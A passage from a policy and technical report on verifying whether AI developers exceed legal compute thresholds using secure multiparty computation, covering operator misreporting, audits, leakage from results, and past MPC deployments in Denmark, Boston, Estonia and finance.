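A could lower its figure without falsifying a record by assuming a utilisation of 32% instead of 40%. Its figure would then be 248 units and the total 998. An auditor would find it hard to tell this from an honest measurement error. It would be safer if operators entered the chip-hours they billed (21.6 million for A) and the servers multiplied them by a factor that the law sets for each type of chip. Chip-hours appear on invoices, so an auditor can check them.

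### Fixing the records before the question

A regulator can make lying harder by having operators commit to their records before they know which developer it will ask about. Each month, every operator would publish a commitment to each customer's usage. A common form is

C = g^m × h^r,

where m is the usage, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public numbers whose relationship nobody knows.

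Suppose A's 45 days of work for the developer ran from late March to early May, with 48 units in March, 207 in April and 55 in May. Multiplying A's commitments to the three monthly figures gives a commitment to their total, 310. When A splits this total into shares for the protocol, it also commits to each share, choosing the random numbers so that the product of these commitments equals the product of the monthly commitments. If A split 240 instead, the products would differ and anyone could see it.

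*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in machine learning. The researchers point out that even a trusted auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if participants give it data other than what they originally used. Their system, Arc, issues short receipts during training and use, and a later audit checks the data against them. It was up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on hashes or on commitments like the one above. That speed matters for large training datasets, but an operator with a few hundred customers could use the simpler method above.

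Commitments prevent an operator from changing its figure at the last moment, but the records behind that figure could still be false. In March, A might not know whether the total would end up close to the threshold, so it would have to start lying before it knew whether lying would help. An operator that owns part of the developer might well know, and it could record too little usage every month or leave out one of the developer's accounts.

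Having the customer also sign each monthly record would catch some of this. An operator could no longer understate an honest customer's usage without the customer noticing, and neither side could later disown the record. Estonia's tax authority tested a similar idea, using secure computation to compare buyers' and sellers' invoices. But buyers and sellers often have opposing interests, while an operator and a developer may both want a low figure, in which case their signatures would show only that they agreed on it.

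### Comparing the records with chips, power and payments

A false figure has to fit with everything else the operator reports. To hide 70 units, A would have to explain what about 4,500 of its chips were doing for 45 days. Each explanation leaves different evidence:

| What A might claim about the chips | What could contradict it |
|---|---|
| They were idle | Electricity readings, temperature and network traffic |
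| Another customer used them | That customer's signed record and payments |
| A used them for its own research | Job logs and staff accounts |
| A no longer had them | Sales records and a count on site |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a form of accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The operator therefore has to account for all its chips, including those it didn't rent to the developer.

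Avellar and Grunewald note that US rules already require some foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, in return for easier access to chips. In their proposed audits, cloud companies would also compare the sum of all customers' usage with the total chip-hours they billed.

Electricity readings are useful only if they are detailed enough. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 4,500 of them could use about 3 megawatts. If A had 100,000 chips at the site, those 3 megawatts would be less than 5% of the chips' maximum draw, and ordinary changes in workload could hide the difference. Readings for each rack would be more informative, but they still wouldn't show whose work was running.

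Payments can link the work to a customer. At a price of $2 per chip-hour, the missing usage would be worth almost $10 million. If A left that revenue out of its accounts, it would also be deceiving shareholders and tax authorities, and its financial auditors might notice. This check is weaker when an operator pays for a stake in a developer with computing credits, because there may be no separate payment to trace.

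If chips signed their own activity counts, an operator could falsify fewer figures, provided nobody extracted the signing keys. Scher and Thiergart raise the risk of key extraction for chips that report their location.

### Auditing a sample

Checking every record would be expensive and would reveal everything the protocol was meant to hide. Auditors can check a random sample instead. Suppose an operator has committed to 1,000 entries and 50 of them are false. The chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one false entry is

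1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941) ≈ 95.8%.

The result depends heavily on how many entries are false:

| False entries among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% | 57 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 5 | 27% | 450 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

An operator hiding 70 units would do best to put them all in one entry. The regulator can make this difficult by requiring a separate entry for each customer and day. A's usage for the developer averaged about 7 units a day, so hiding 70 units would take at least ten false entries, or an obvious gap of several days. The operator must also commit to the entries before anyone draws the sample, and neither side should be able to control the draw.

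A sample of entries can't include usage that the operator never recorded, so auditors should also sample from the chip inventory. They could pick 60 random combinations of a chip and an hour and ask whose job was running. If A had 100,000 chips and was hiding the work of 4,500 of them, the sample would include at least one hidden job about 94% of the time. The auditors would still need job logs or network records to recognise it.

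Either method reveals some of what the protocol kept secret. If the developer's usage was steady, an auditor who saw three of its 45 daily entries could estimate A's whole figure quite accurately. The entries might also include data about customers unrelated to the investigation. An independent auditor could limit what the regulator learns by opening the entries and reporting only whether they were correct. The operators would then have to trust the auditor with only part of their data.

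### When inspectors see fake servers

A US criminal case suggests that even people who visit a data center to check it can be deceived. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. Avellar and Grunewald identify the manufacturer as Super Micro. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China.

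To hide this, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. They allegedly used some for the manufacturer's August 2025 audit and prepared some of the same ones for a later Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a defendant (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). He allegedly used companies he owned to hide who the servers were for (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). A broker has pleaded guilty, and the manufacturer's co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips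 to China*).

The same trick could mislead a compute audit, since replicas in a registered data center would make the chips look idle there while the real ones ran elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and verify who is showing them around. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest a stronger check in which a running chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. They also consider video inspections, but warn that AI could convincingly fake a live feed.

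### When lying pays

No audit catches every lie, so penalties have to make up the difference. An operator that thinks only about money has no reason to lie if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches the lie and proves it, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from lying.

Suppose hiding the usage is worth $20 million to the operator, and the regulator audits a quarter of all operators each year. If an audit finds a false entry 95.8% of the time, the probability p of catching it is about 0.24, and the penalty has to exceed about $84 million to make hiding the usage unprofitable. If the operator also loses the $20 million when the regulator catches it, a penalty of about $64 million is enough.

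Penalties under current law may be too small, and they apply to developers. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would not deter a lie worth $20 million even if the regulator were certain to discover it. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A law that relied on operators' figures would need penalties for operators as well. Personal liability might deter managers more than a fine on the company would. In the server case, the main export charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

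High penalties would be unfair for honest errors, so the law could reserve them for falsified or missing records and require only a correction for reasonable mistakes. That leniency is another reason to ask operators for chip-hours instead of estimated FLOP, because a false chip-hour count is harder to excuse as a mistake.

The formula leaves out employees, who can raise p without an audit. Hiding 4,500 chips would probably involve people in billing, operations and sales, and any of them could tell the regulator. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their checks rely partly on material from the company under investigation. They argue that each check still makes evasion harder, and that using several together makes it harder still.

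### Chips outside the scheme

A regulator can audit only the operators it knows about. If D isn't part of the scheme, the total will be only 910 even if the other four report honestly. An answer of "over" remains valid when an operator is missing, because the missing usage could only increase the total, but "not over" means little unless the regulator is confident it has included every large supplier.

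Developers' own data centers are the most obvious gap, because no outside supplier records their usage. One solution would be to require such a developer to enter its own figure, counting its chips at full capacity unless it could show that it had used less. For 5,000 H100s over a year, full capacity would be about 1,560 units, compared with 624 at 40% utilisation. The developer would then have a good reason to keep reliable records and let an auditor see them.

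The regulator also has to find out who owns chips. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make chips and a hidden building may be hard to detect. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that training spread across sites too small to require registration could escape compute rules, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

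Comparing manufacturers' sales with the chips that operators have registered would show roughly how many chips are missing. Suppose manufacturers had sold a million H100s and operators had registered 950,000. Hardware failures would explain only a small part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. If one developer used all 50,000 missing chips, it could perform about 1,540 units of training in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A register that covered 95% of chips could therefore still miss all the compute used to train a model over the threshold.

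Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the agency then began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A compute regulator could likewise look at chip sales, new electricity connections and reports from employees, none of which depend on an operator having registered.

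## What the result itself gives away

Even when every operator has registered, reports honestly and follows the protocol, anyone who sees the result can infer something about the inputs. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) point out in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* that standard security definitions do not limit how much a participant might deduce this way.

### What one operator can work out

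With two operators, an exact total hides nothing. If A supplied 600 units and B supplied 460, and both see the total of 1,060, each subtracts its own figure and gets the other's. With five operators, each learns only the sum of the other four. A yes-or-no answer gives each operator a lower limit instead:

| Operator | Its own units | Others' sum, from the exact total | Others' sum, from "over 1,000" |
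|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 750 | More than 690 |
| B | 270 | 790 | More than 730 |
| C | 240 | 820 | More than 760 |
| D | 150 | 910 | More than 850 |
| E | 90 | 970 | More than 910 |

Every limit in the last column is 60 units below the true sum, because the total is 60 units over the threshold. If the total had been 5,000, D would still have learned only that the others supplied more than 850. The answer is therefore most revealing when the total is close to the threshold.

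Baccarini and colleagues measured how much protection the other contributors provide when the result is an exact sum. Their example was a study of the gender pay gap in Boston, whose designers had recommended at least five contributors. They count "spectators", meaning contributors who are neither the target nor working with the attacker. If everyone's figures follow the same bell curve, the sum removes

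½ × log₂((n + 1) / n)

bits of the attacker's uncertainty about one target, where n is the number of spectators. When B wants to know A's figure, the spectators are C, D and E, and the loss is about 0.21 bits. In practical terms, B's range of plausible guesses becomes about 13% narrower. With one spectator it would become 29% narrower, and with none B would know the figure exactly. For salaries, five spectators kept the loss below 5% of the original uncertainty, and reducing it to 1% took 24.

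Operators differ in size far more than this model assumes. If operator A supplies almost all the compute, the total is close to A's own figure, no matter how many small operators there are.

### The rules statistical offices use

Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish totals such as the combined turnover of a region's mining companies. Each company knows its own turnover and would like to know its rivals'. The offices therefore test every total before they release it.

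The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting published statistics, gives three as the usual minimum, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act of 1947 forbids official reports from disclosing the number of returns behind a figure if there were fewer than five. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) refers to five as a minimum threshold but says that meeting it isn't enough.

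Under a dominance rule, which also takes size into account, a total is unsafe if the n largest contributors account for more than k% of it. With n = 1 and k = 90, for example, no company may account for more than 90%. The second largest company can still sometimes estimate the largest company's figure closely. If a developer rents 600 units from A, 440 from B and 20 from C, A's share is only 57%, so the total passes. But B can subtract its own 440 from the total of 1,060 and conclude that A supplied at most 620, which is 3.3% too high.

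The p% rule deals with this directly. If T is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is safe when

(T − x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ p / 100.

The left side is the relative error the second-largest contributor makes when it estimates the largest contributor's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The British guidance illustrates the rule with p = 10. In the five-operator example, the three smaller operators supplied 480 units against A's 310, so the ratio is 155% and the total passes. Even if B, C and D pooled their figures, their estimate of A's would be 29% too high. For the developer with 600, 440 and 20 units, the ratio is 3.3% and the total fails. It would pass only if the smaller suppliers together provided at least 60 units. With only two suppliers the ratio is always zero, so no choice of p makes an exact total safe.

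The handbook says offices must keep p secret. If B knew that a total of 1,060 had passed the test with p = 10, it could lower its upper limit for A from 790 to 718, because a larger figure for A would have failed.

These rules don't transfer directly to a compute threshold. When a total fails the rules, a statistical office leaves the entry blank or gets written consent from the companies whose figures it could reveal. A regulator that left the entry blank would exempt every developer with two suppliers, and developers could arrange to have two. The rules are more useful for deciding who may see an exact total, if the law allows anyone to see one.

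### Asking again

A single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average. An exact total between 0 and 10,000 carries up to 13.3 bits, so a regulator that can choose a new threshold each time can recover it in at most 14 questions, halving the range with each one. For the developer with 1,060 units, the search takes 13:

| Question | "Is the total over …?" | Answer | Remaining range |
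|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | No | 0–5,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | No | 0–2,500 |
| 3 | 1,250 | No | 0–1,250 |
| 4 | 625 | Yes | 626–1,250 |
| 8 | 1,055 | Yes | 1,056–1,094 |
| 13 | 1,059 | Yes | 1,060 |

After four questions, the range is already about as narrow as the 30% measurement error allows. Later questions would add little to the regulator's knowledge of the developer's real compute, but they would still expose the figures the operators reported.

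Operators could run the same search if they received the answers. Baccarini and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing by changing its own input to an exact sum, since subtracting that input always leaves the same total for the others. Changing the input to a comparison can reveal more. If D enters 91 units instead of 150, the answer is still "over", but if it enters 90, the answer becomes "not over", and D then knows that the others supplied exactly 910.

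Changing the list of operators is even quicker. If the regulator gets exact totals of 1,060 with E and 970 without it, the difference is E's 90 units. Baccarini and colleagues confirm that a second run with the same contributors minus one completely reveals the missing contributor's input. Yes-or-no answers leak information in this way too. In the example, the answer is "over" with E and "not over" without it, so E must be one of the developer's suppliers, which may itself be secret.

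The same subtraction works on totals from different periods, even if nobody intends an attack. Suppose A to D supplied 970 units in one quarter and the total rose to 1,060 in the next, when E signed its first contract with the developer. If the others' usage stayed the same, E supplied 90. If their usage had grown by 5%, the total would have risen by about 139, and anyone who attributed the whole rise to E would overestimate its usage by more than half. Ordinary growth therefore gives some protection, but not when the customer has reserved a fixed number of chips and the operators count reserved time. When an operator leaves, the fall in the total exposes its usage in the same way.

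Overlapping periods cause a similar problem. If the regulator can choose the dates, it can request totals for January to March and January to April, then subtract to get April's usage. If yearly totals are reported every month on a rolling basis, the difference between two successive totals is the newest month's usage minus that of the month that dropped out. A regulator that asks a yes-or-no question every month will learn that the total is close to 1,000 when the answer changes.

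### Small overlaps between customer lists

Screening adds another source of leakage, because the operators' customer lists may have very few entries in common. *Private set intersection (PSI)*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, describes two ways a sum over shared entries can expose those entries. The guidance covers personal data, but the same arithmetic applies to companies.

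If the intersection is small, only one combination of entries may fit the sum, which is how B could tell from a total of 290 that it shared the developer and the bank with A. A single very large value can also reveal that a customer is on both lists. B's three customers used 270, 45 and 20 units, so any sum above 65 must include the developer's 270.

The ICO recommends agreeing on a minimum intersection size, stopping the protocol automatically if the result would fall below it, and removing outliers. It also warns against "over-analysis", which means running many intersections to include or exclude a particular entry, and recommends limiting the rate of queries. Query limits suit a compute regulator well, but removing outliers does not, because a developer near the legal threshold is an outlier by definition and is the only kind of customer the screening is meant to find. A minimum intersection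 size has a similar problem, since very few customers operate at that scale. These problems are another reason to calculate a separate total for each customer on secret shares and never release the sizes or sums of intersections.

### What is already public

An attacker usually has some information about the other contributors already. Statisticians allow for this with the prior-posterior, or (p,q), rule, which assumes that the second-largest contributor can already estimate the sum of the smaller ones to within q%. If public information let B estimate the 480 units from C, D and E to within 30%, and B then saw the exact total, it could place A's figure between 166 and 454 units. Without the public information, the range would be 0 to 790. To estimate A's figure to within 10%, B would need to estimate the sum of the other three to within about 6.5%.

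Public information about the largest developers is now surprisingly detailed. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing names its main suppliers and what it has promised to pay them. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the version of 2 November 2026 lists these minimums:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
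| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

A supplier's filings can also expose a customer. SpaceX's prospectus stated that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to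 2045*, 2026).

A rival could use such contracts to estimate each supplier's share of an exact total. If a developer had only the three suppliers in the table and a total of 1,060 units, a rival who split the total in proportion to the yearly averages would get about 510, 340 and 210. The estimate would be rough, because the suppliers use different chips at different prices and deliver capacity in stages, and because minimum payments don't measure use.

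Outside researchers also estimate the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the holdings of the largest cloud companies. To estimate how many Nvidia chips each one bought, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and checks them against the companies' capital spending. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much developers use, in chips equivalent to an H100. The last column below converts these estimates into the time each developer would need to perform 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and an H100's 16-bit speed:

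| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.8 |

If a regulator asked whether any of these five had used more than 10^26 FLOP in a quarter for all purposes, everyone would know the answer in advance, so it would reveal nothing and be of no use. The question is informative for smaller developers, or if the operators can count only the compute used to train one model.

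The estimates are still too imprecise to replace operators' records. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their exact chips, so the researchers often work from power capacity and spending, with some guesswork. Annual payments and year-end estimates also don't show a sudden jump in use during one month. For a well-known developer, timing and actual use are probably the main secrets left to protect. Anthropic treats them as valuable. Forlini reports that its prospectus warns that suppliers that are also rivals may "gain insight" into its compute requirements.

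### Limiting the leak

Fixing a single threshold in law prevents the 14-question search without any disadvantage to the regulator. Using two limits, 770 and 1,430, to allow for measurement error would leave only three possible answers, which reveal at most about 1.6 bits. The rules also have to fix the reporting dates and the list of operators, since changing either lets someone subtract one result from another. If an operator corrects a mistake, the new run should replace the old one, and nobody should see both results.

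Query limits keep the remaining leakage small. Asking one yes-or-no question per developer per quarter reveals at most four bits about each developer per year, on average. The servers can enforce the limit by refusing to run any query that isn't on the approved schedule. If several regulators use the system, they need a shared count of queries, because answers at different thresholds can be combined.

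Requiring a minimum number of contributors works well for published statistics, where the regulator might report the combined usage of many developers. For a query about one developer, the requirement would create a loophole, because the system would refuse to report the total for a developer with only two suppliers. The minimum would also have to count only operators with usage above zero, so a refusal would reveal that the developer has few suppliers.

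Delaying publication helps because recent business data can be particularly valuable to competitors, as the Government Analysis Function notes. A two-year-old total reveals little about the chips a developer is renting now. But the regulator needs the result promptly, so the delay can apply only to publication.

Adding random noise would protect the operators but produce some wrong answers near the threshold. Laplace noise, the standard choice in differential privacy, would change the correct "over" to "not over" about 41% of the time if its scale matched A's 310 units.

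Giving the result only to the regulator is the most effective defence against rivals, because they then have no total to subtract their own figures from. But the regulator's later actions can reveal the result. If it publicly opens an investigation a week after a scheduled query, the operators can guess what the result was. The EU's AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so once a model is listed, its developer's suppliers may be able to deduce as much as if they had seen the result.

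## Secure aggregation between organisations in practice

Companies and public bodies have used secret sharing on real confidential data since 2008. The cryptography has mostly worked. Getting permission to use the data has often taken longer than the computation, and mistakes are hard to find because nobody can see the figures.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

In 2008 several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contracts to deliver a certain amount each to Danisco, the only company that processed the Danish crop. When the EU cut its support for sugar beet, production had to move to the farms where it paid best, so the farmers needed a market for these contracts. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* describes the auction that Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built for trading them.

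The difficulty was deciding who should run the auction. Bids reveal a farmer's financial position, and Danisco could have used them when it renegotiated prices. But the auction couldn't go ahead without Danisco, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been very expensive, so Danisco, the growers' association and the research project each ran one server.

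Software in each farmer's browser split the bids using Shamir's secret sharing, so any two of the three servers could have colluded to read them. The protocol was secure only against semi-honest servers. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the three hosts seriously suspected the others of attacking the system, and none wanted responsibility for storing the bids.

The 1,229 bidders could each say how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, for a total of about 9 million numbers. The servers, three ordinary laptops on a local network, added up supply and demand and used about 12 comparisons to find the price where the two met. Talviste (2015) reports in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* that the computation took about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting shares. The farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights and used the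 system again in later years.

Nobody checked whether the bids were honest. Checking was unnecessary because a bid was an offer to trade, and a farmer who entered a false one risked buying or selling at a bad price.

### Wage data in Boston and Massachusetts

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city government, wanted to measure the local gender pay gap from employers' payrolls. At first no outside body would risk holding the raw data. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes the protocol that the council first used in 2015 to solve this problem. Each company adds random masks to its pay totals. Boston University's server receives the masked totals, and only the council can decrypt the masks. Neither can read a company's figures unless the two collude, and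 the protocol assumes both are semi-honest.

In 2017, 114 companies entered data on 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. The project's 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and one company among a hundred has little effect on the average.

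Honest mistakes were a bigger concern. Lapets and colleagues warn that a wrong entry affects the whole result and is often impossible to correct, since nobody can see which entry is wrong. One such problem arose in March 2018, when nine companies used a version of the software to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted figures only up to 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger. The researchers converted all the shares to a larger modulus, 2^40, without revealing them, but they had learned that this company's figure was above 4.3 billion. That did little harm, because anyone could infer as much from the company's published accounts. A similar error might do more harm to an operator by revealing information about its compute usage.

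In 2024, Massachusetts passed a law requiring employers with 100 or more staff to send the state their workforce reports. The state chose Boston University to build the platform for analysing them (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage*). The statistical analysis runs on ORQ (Boston University, *From Data to Policy*, 2025). The state received 3,014 forms from private employers in 2025 (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard*, 2025) and 1,526 submissions covering about 760,000 employees in 2026 (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026). The forms list employees by job category, race and sex, but not their pay.

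The state names MPC among its safeguards, but employers don't split their figures before sending them. The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that they upload the forms as PDF or image files to the state secretary's website. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 32* (2024), the secretary then passes the reports to the labour office. The state therefore receives readable forms, and MPC can protect the data only in the later analysis. The voluntary scheme offered companies secrecy from everyone partly to persuade them to join, and the state no longer needed to offer this once the law required them to report.

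### Linking tax and education records in Estonia

Estonian universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because they took jobs. The tax authority had the income data to test this but normally released it only for groups of at least three similar people. In a 2014 trial, this rule excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students, according to Bogdanov (2015).

Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues linked the records under MPC instead, as they describe in *Students and Taxes* (2016). The education ministry and the tax authority each split their records into three random shares, which went to servers run by the state's information system authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica, the company that makes the software. Outside researchers sent queries to the servers and received only summary statistics. The protocol was secure against semi-honest hosts, who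 also signed a contract not to collude and to delete the shares on an agreed date. The two bodies already kept these official records for their own work, so there was little reason to suspect anyone of falsifying them for the study.

The servers held 623,361 education records and about 10.5 million tax records. Preparing them for analysis took 385 hours of computing, more than six times as long as a larger set of test data had taken on a laboratory network. The researchers' internet connection failed during long queries about 25 times, and each time the hosts had to restart the servers. A restart could take a whole working day because three organisations had to coordinate it.

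Some mistakes went unnoticed for weeks. The software treated a person's whole income as missing if one part of it was blank, so most students appeared to have earned nothing. Fixing this took six days of computing, and then the analyst accidentally ran the old version and lost another eight. A third mistake mixed up the codes for students' study status. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the researchers found this mistake too late to redo everything before the hosts shut down the servers and deleted the shares on 1 July 2015. The final report omitted some graphs as a result.

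The approvals took longer than the computing. In January 2014, Estonia's data protection authority replied that the study needed no permit because, in its view, the servers would not be processing personal data. The real records arrived only in March 2015, after a code review, tests and several contracts. The finance ministry's reviewers found the software well made but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so they relied on earlier review by other researchers. In one step, the education ministry still sent the tax authority a readable list of student IDs so that the tax authority could select the right records.

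The study found that computing students worked no more than other students during their bachelor's degrees. To test the method, the researchers repeated the study on anonymised data. That version lost 10% to 30% of the sample, and its estimates were off by 4% to 13%. Researchers have since used the software for a study of pupils with special educational needs, according to Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study*.

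### When Estonia chose plain data

The same tax authority turned down MPC for a task much closer to checking compute. It estimated that Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid value-added tax, partly because companies hid sales to one another. In 2013 the government proposed that companies report their invoices every month, so the authority could compare what sellers and buyers declared. The president blocked the law, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

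In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe a prototype meant to answer that objection. Companies would split their invoices among three servers, run by the tax authority, a traders' association and a government registry agency. The servers would compare sales with purchases, and the tax authority would receive only a risk score for each company. It could then ask to see the records of suspicious companies. Like the student study, the prototype assumed semi-honest servers.

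The developers needed only 3.5 person-months to build the prototype, and they tested it on invented invoices. They estimated that processing a month of real data, about 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, would take ten days on hardware costing €20,000. The authority's existing process took three days. The developers thought they could make the prototype ten times faster.

The tax authority's officials agreed that the prototype was more secure than anything they had. They mainly objected that the other two hosts would have to know which calculations the servers were running, because the authority wanted to keep its methods for detecting fraud secret. Meanwhile the government revised the law to give companies more time and meet other concerns, and the president let it pass. The authority went ahead with an unencrypted system, due to start in late 2014.

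This objection is weaker for compute, because a legal threshold is public and the servers can apply a secret screening limit without seeing it. But a regulator that also wanted to look for patterns that suggest evasion might be as reluctant as the Estonian authority to show its method to the other hosts.

An Estonian trade association for technology companies also stopped using MPC, after using it twice in 2011 to compare members' profits, labour costs and other figures. Talviste reports that the association's board decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. The privacy had been weaker than it looked, because although three companies hosted the servers, one person administered all of them and could have recombined the shares to reveal members' figures.

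### Pilots in the US government

Every few years the US Department of Education publishes figures on how much aid students receive. To produce them, its survey office sends students' social security numbers to the office that keeps the loan and grant records and gets back the students' financial details. In spring 2021, Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute tested a way to calculate the average amounts without this exchange, using private set intersection to match the students and MPC to compute the statistics. *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration* reports that 123 experiments took 4.8 hours of processor time on two cloud machines and that the results were accurate when compared with the department's published report for 2015–16. It doesn't say whether the protocol would have withstood a malicious party.

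One analyst from the institute, with no significant background in programming or cryptography, ran all the experiments inside the department's network. This suggests the software is easy to use. But because one person ran everything, the trial didn't test how two offices that don't trust each other would run it together. Galois, the company that built the prototype, later wrote that the program had "yet to be rolled out". It is unclear whether the department has adopted it since.

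A newer project shows how slow the first steps can be. The US National Science Foundation's statistics centre funded a $1.35 million case study of MPC, scheduled to run from September 2025 to August 2026. The study used only synthetic data, which imitates the statistical properties of real records. Even so, America's DataHub's *Secure Multiparty Computation* reports that a request to JPMorgan Chase for synthetic data was still unresolved after about three months, because the bank's terms restricted sharing the data with other agencies. The first financial dataset the team obtained lacked variables the study needed. Lawyers, including those at the Department of Veterans Affairs, advised that new data agreements designed for this kind of technology could not be completed within 10 to 11 months. One hospital preferred a hashing-based method simply because it had seen another study use it.

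### Financial supervision

Banking is the closest parallel to compute, since a few large rivals report to one regulator and guard their figures from each other. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) proposed in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* that banks use MPC to publish totals, such as the industry's debt or its exposure to one type of loan. Regulators and investors could then see risk building up without learning any bank's position.

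"Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures" (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) presents a protocol for computing sums with masks that cancel in the total, much like the pairwise masks described earlier. The paper illustrates it with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. These figures were already public, so this was a demonstration and not a deployment. The protocol's security proof assumes that the banks neither cheat nor collude.

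Abbe and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't make banks report truthfully, and they would rely on regulators' existing examinations and penalties. They also argue that banks would have less reason to lie, because the main motive for hiding a figure disappears once nobody else can see it. That is plausible for a bank that worries only about its competitors, but not when the total itself has consequences. An operator that wants to keep a customer under the compute threshold gains from reporting a false figure even if nobody else can see it.

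They expected banks to join voluntarily because the costs were so low. Later experiments have dealt with money laundering, where a criminal can spread payments over several banks much as a developer can spread work over several operators. In Project Aurora, reported in 2023, the Bank for International Settlements tested privacy-protecting ways to detect such schemes, but it too used synthetic data. Since April 2024, Singapore's COSMIC platform has instead let six large banks exchange readable information about customers who show signs of financial crime, under a law written for the purpose.

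### What is different about compute

Most of these projects never had to deal with a participant who stood to gain by lying:

| Project | Who supplied the figures | What made them believable | What the result was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | 1,229 farmers | A bid was an offer to trade | Setting a price |
| Boston wages | 114 companies in 2017 | One company could barely change the average | Public statistics |
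| Estonian students | Two government bodies | They were existing official records | Research |
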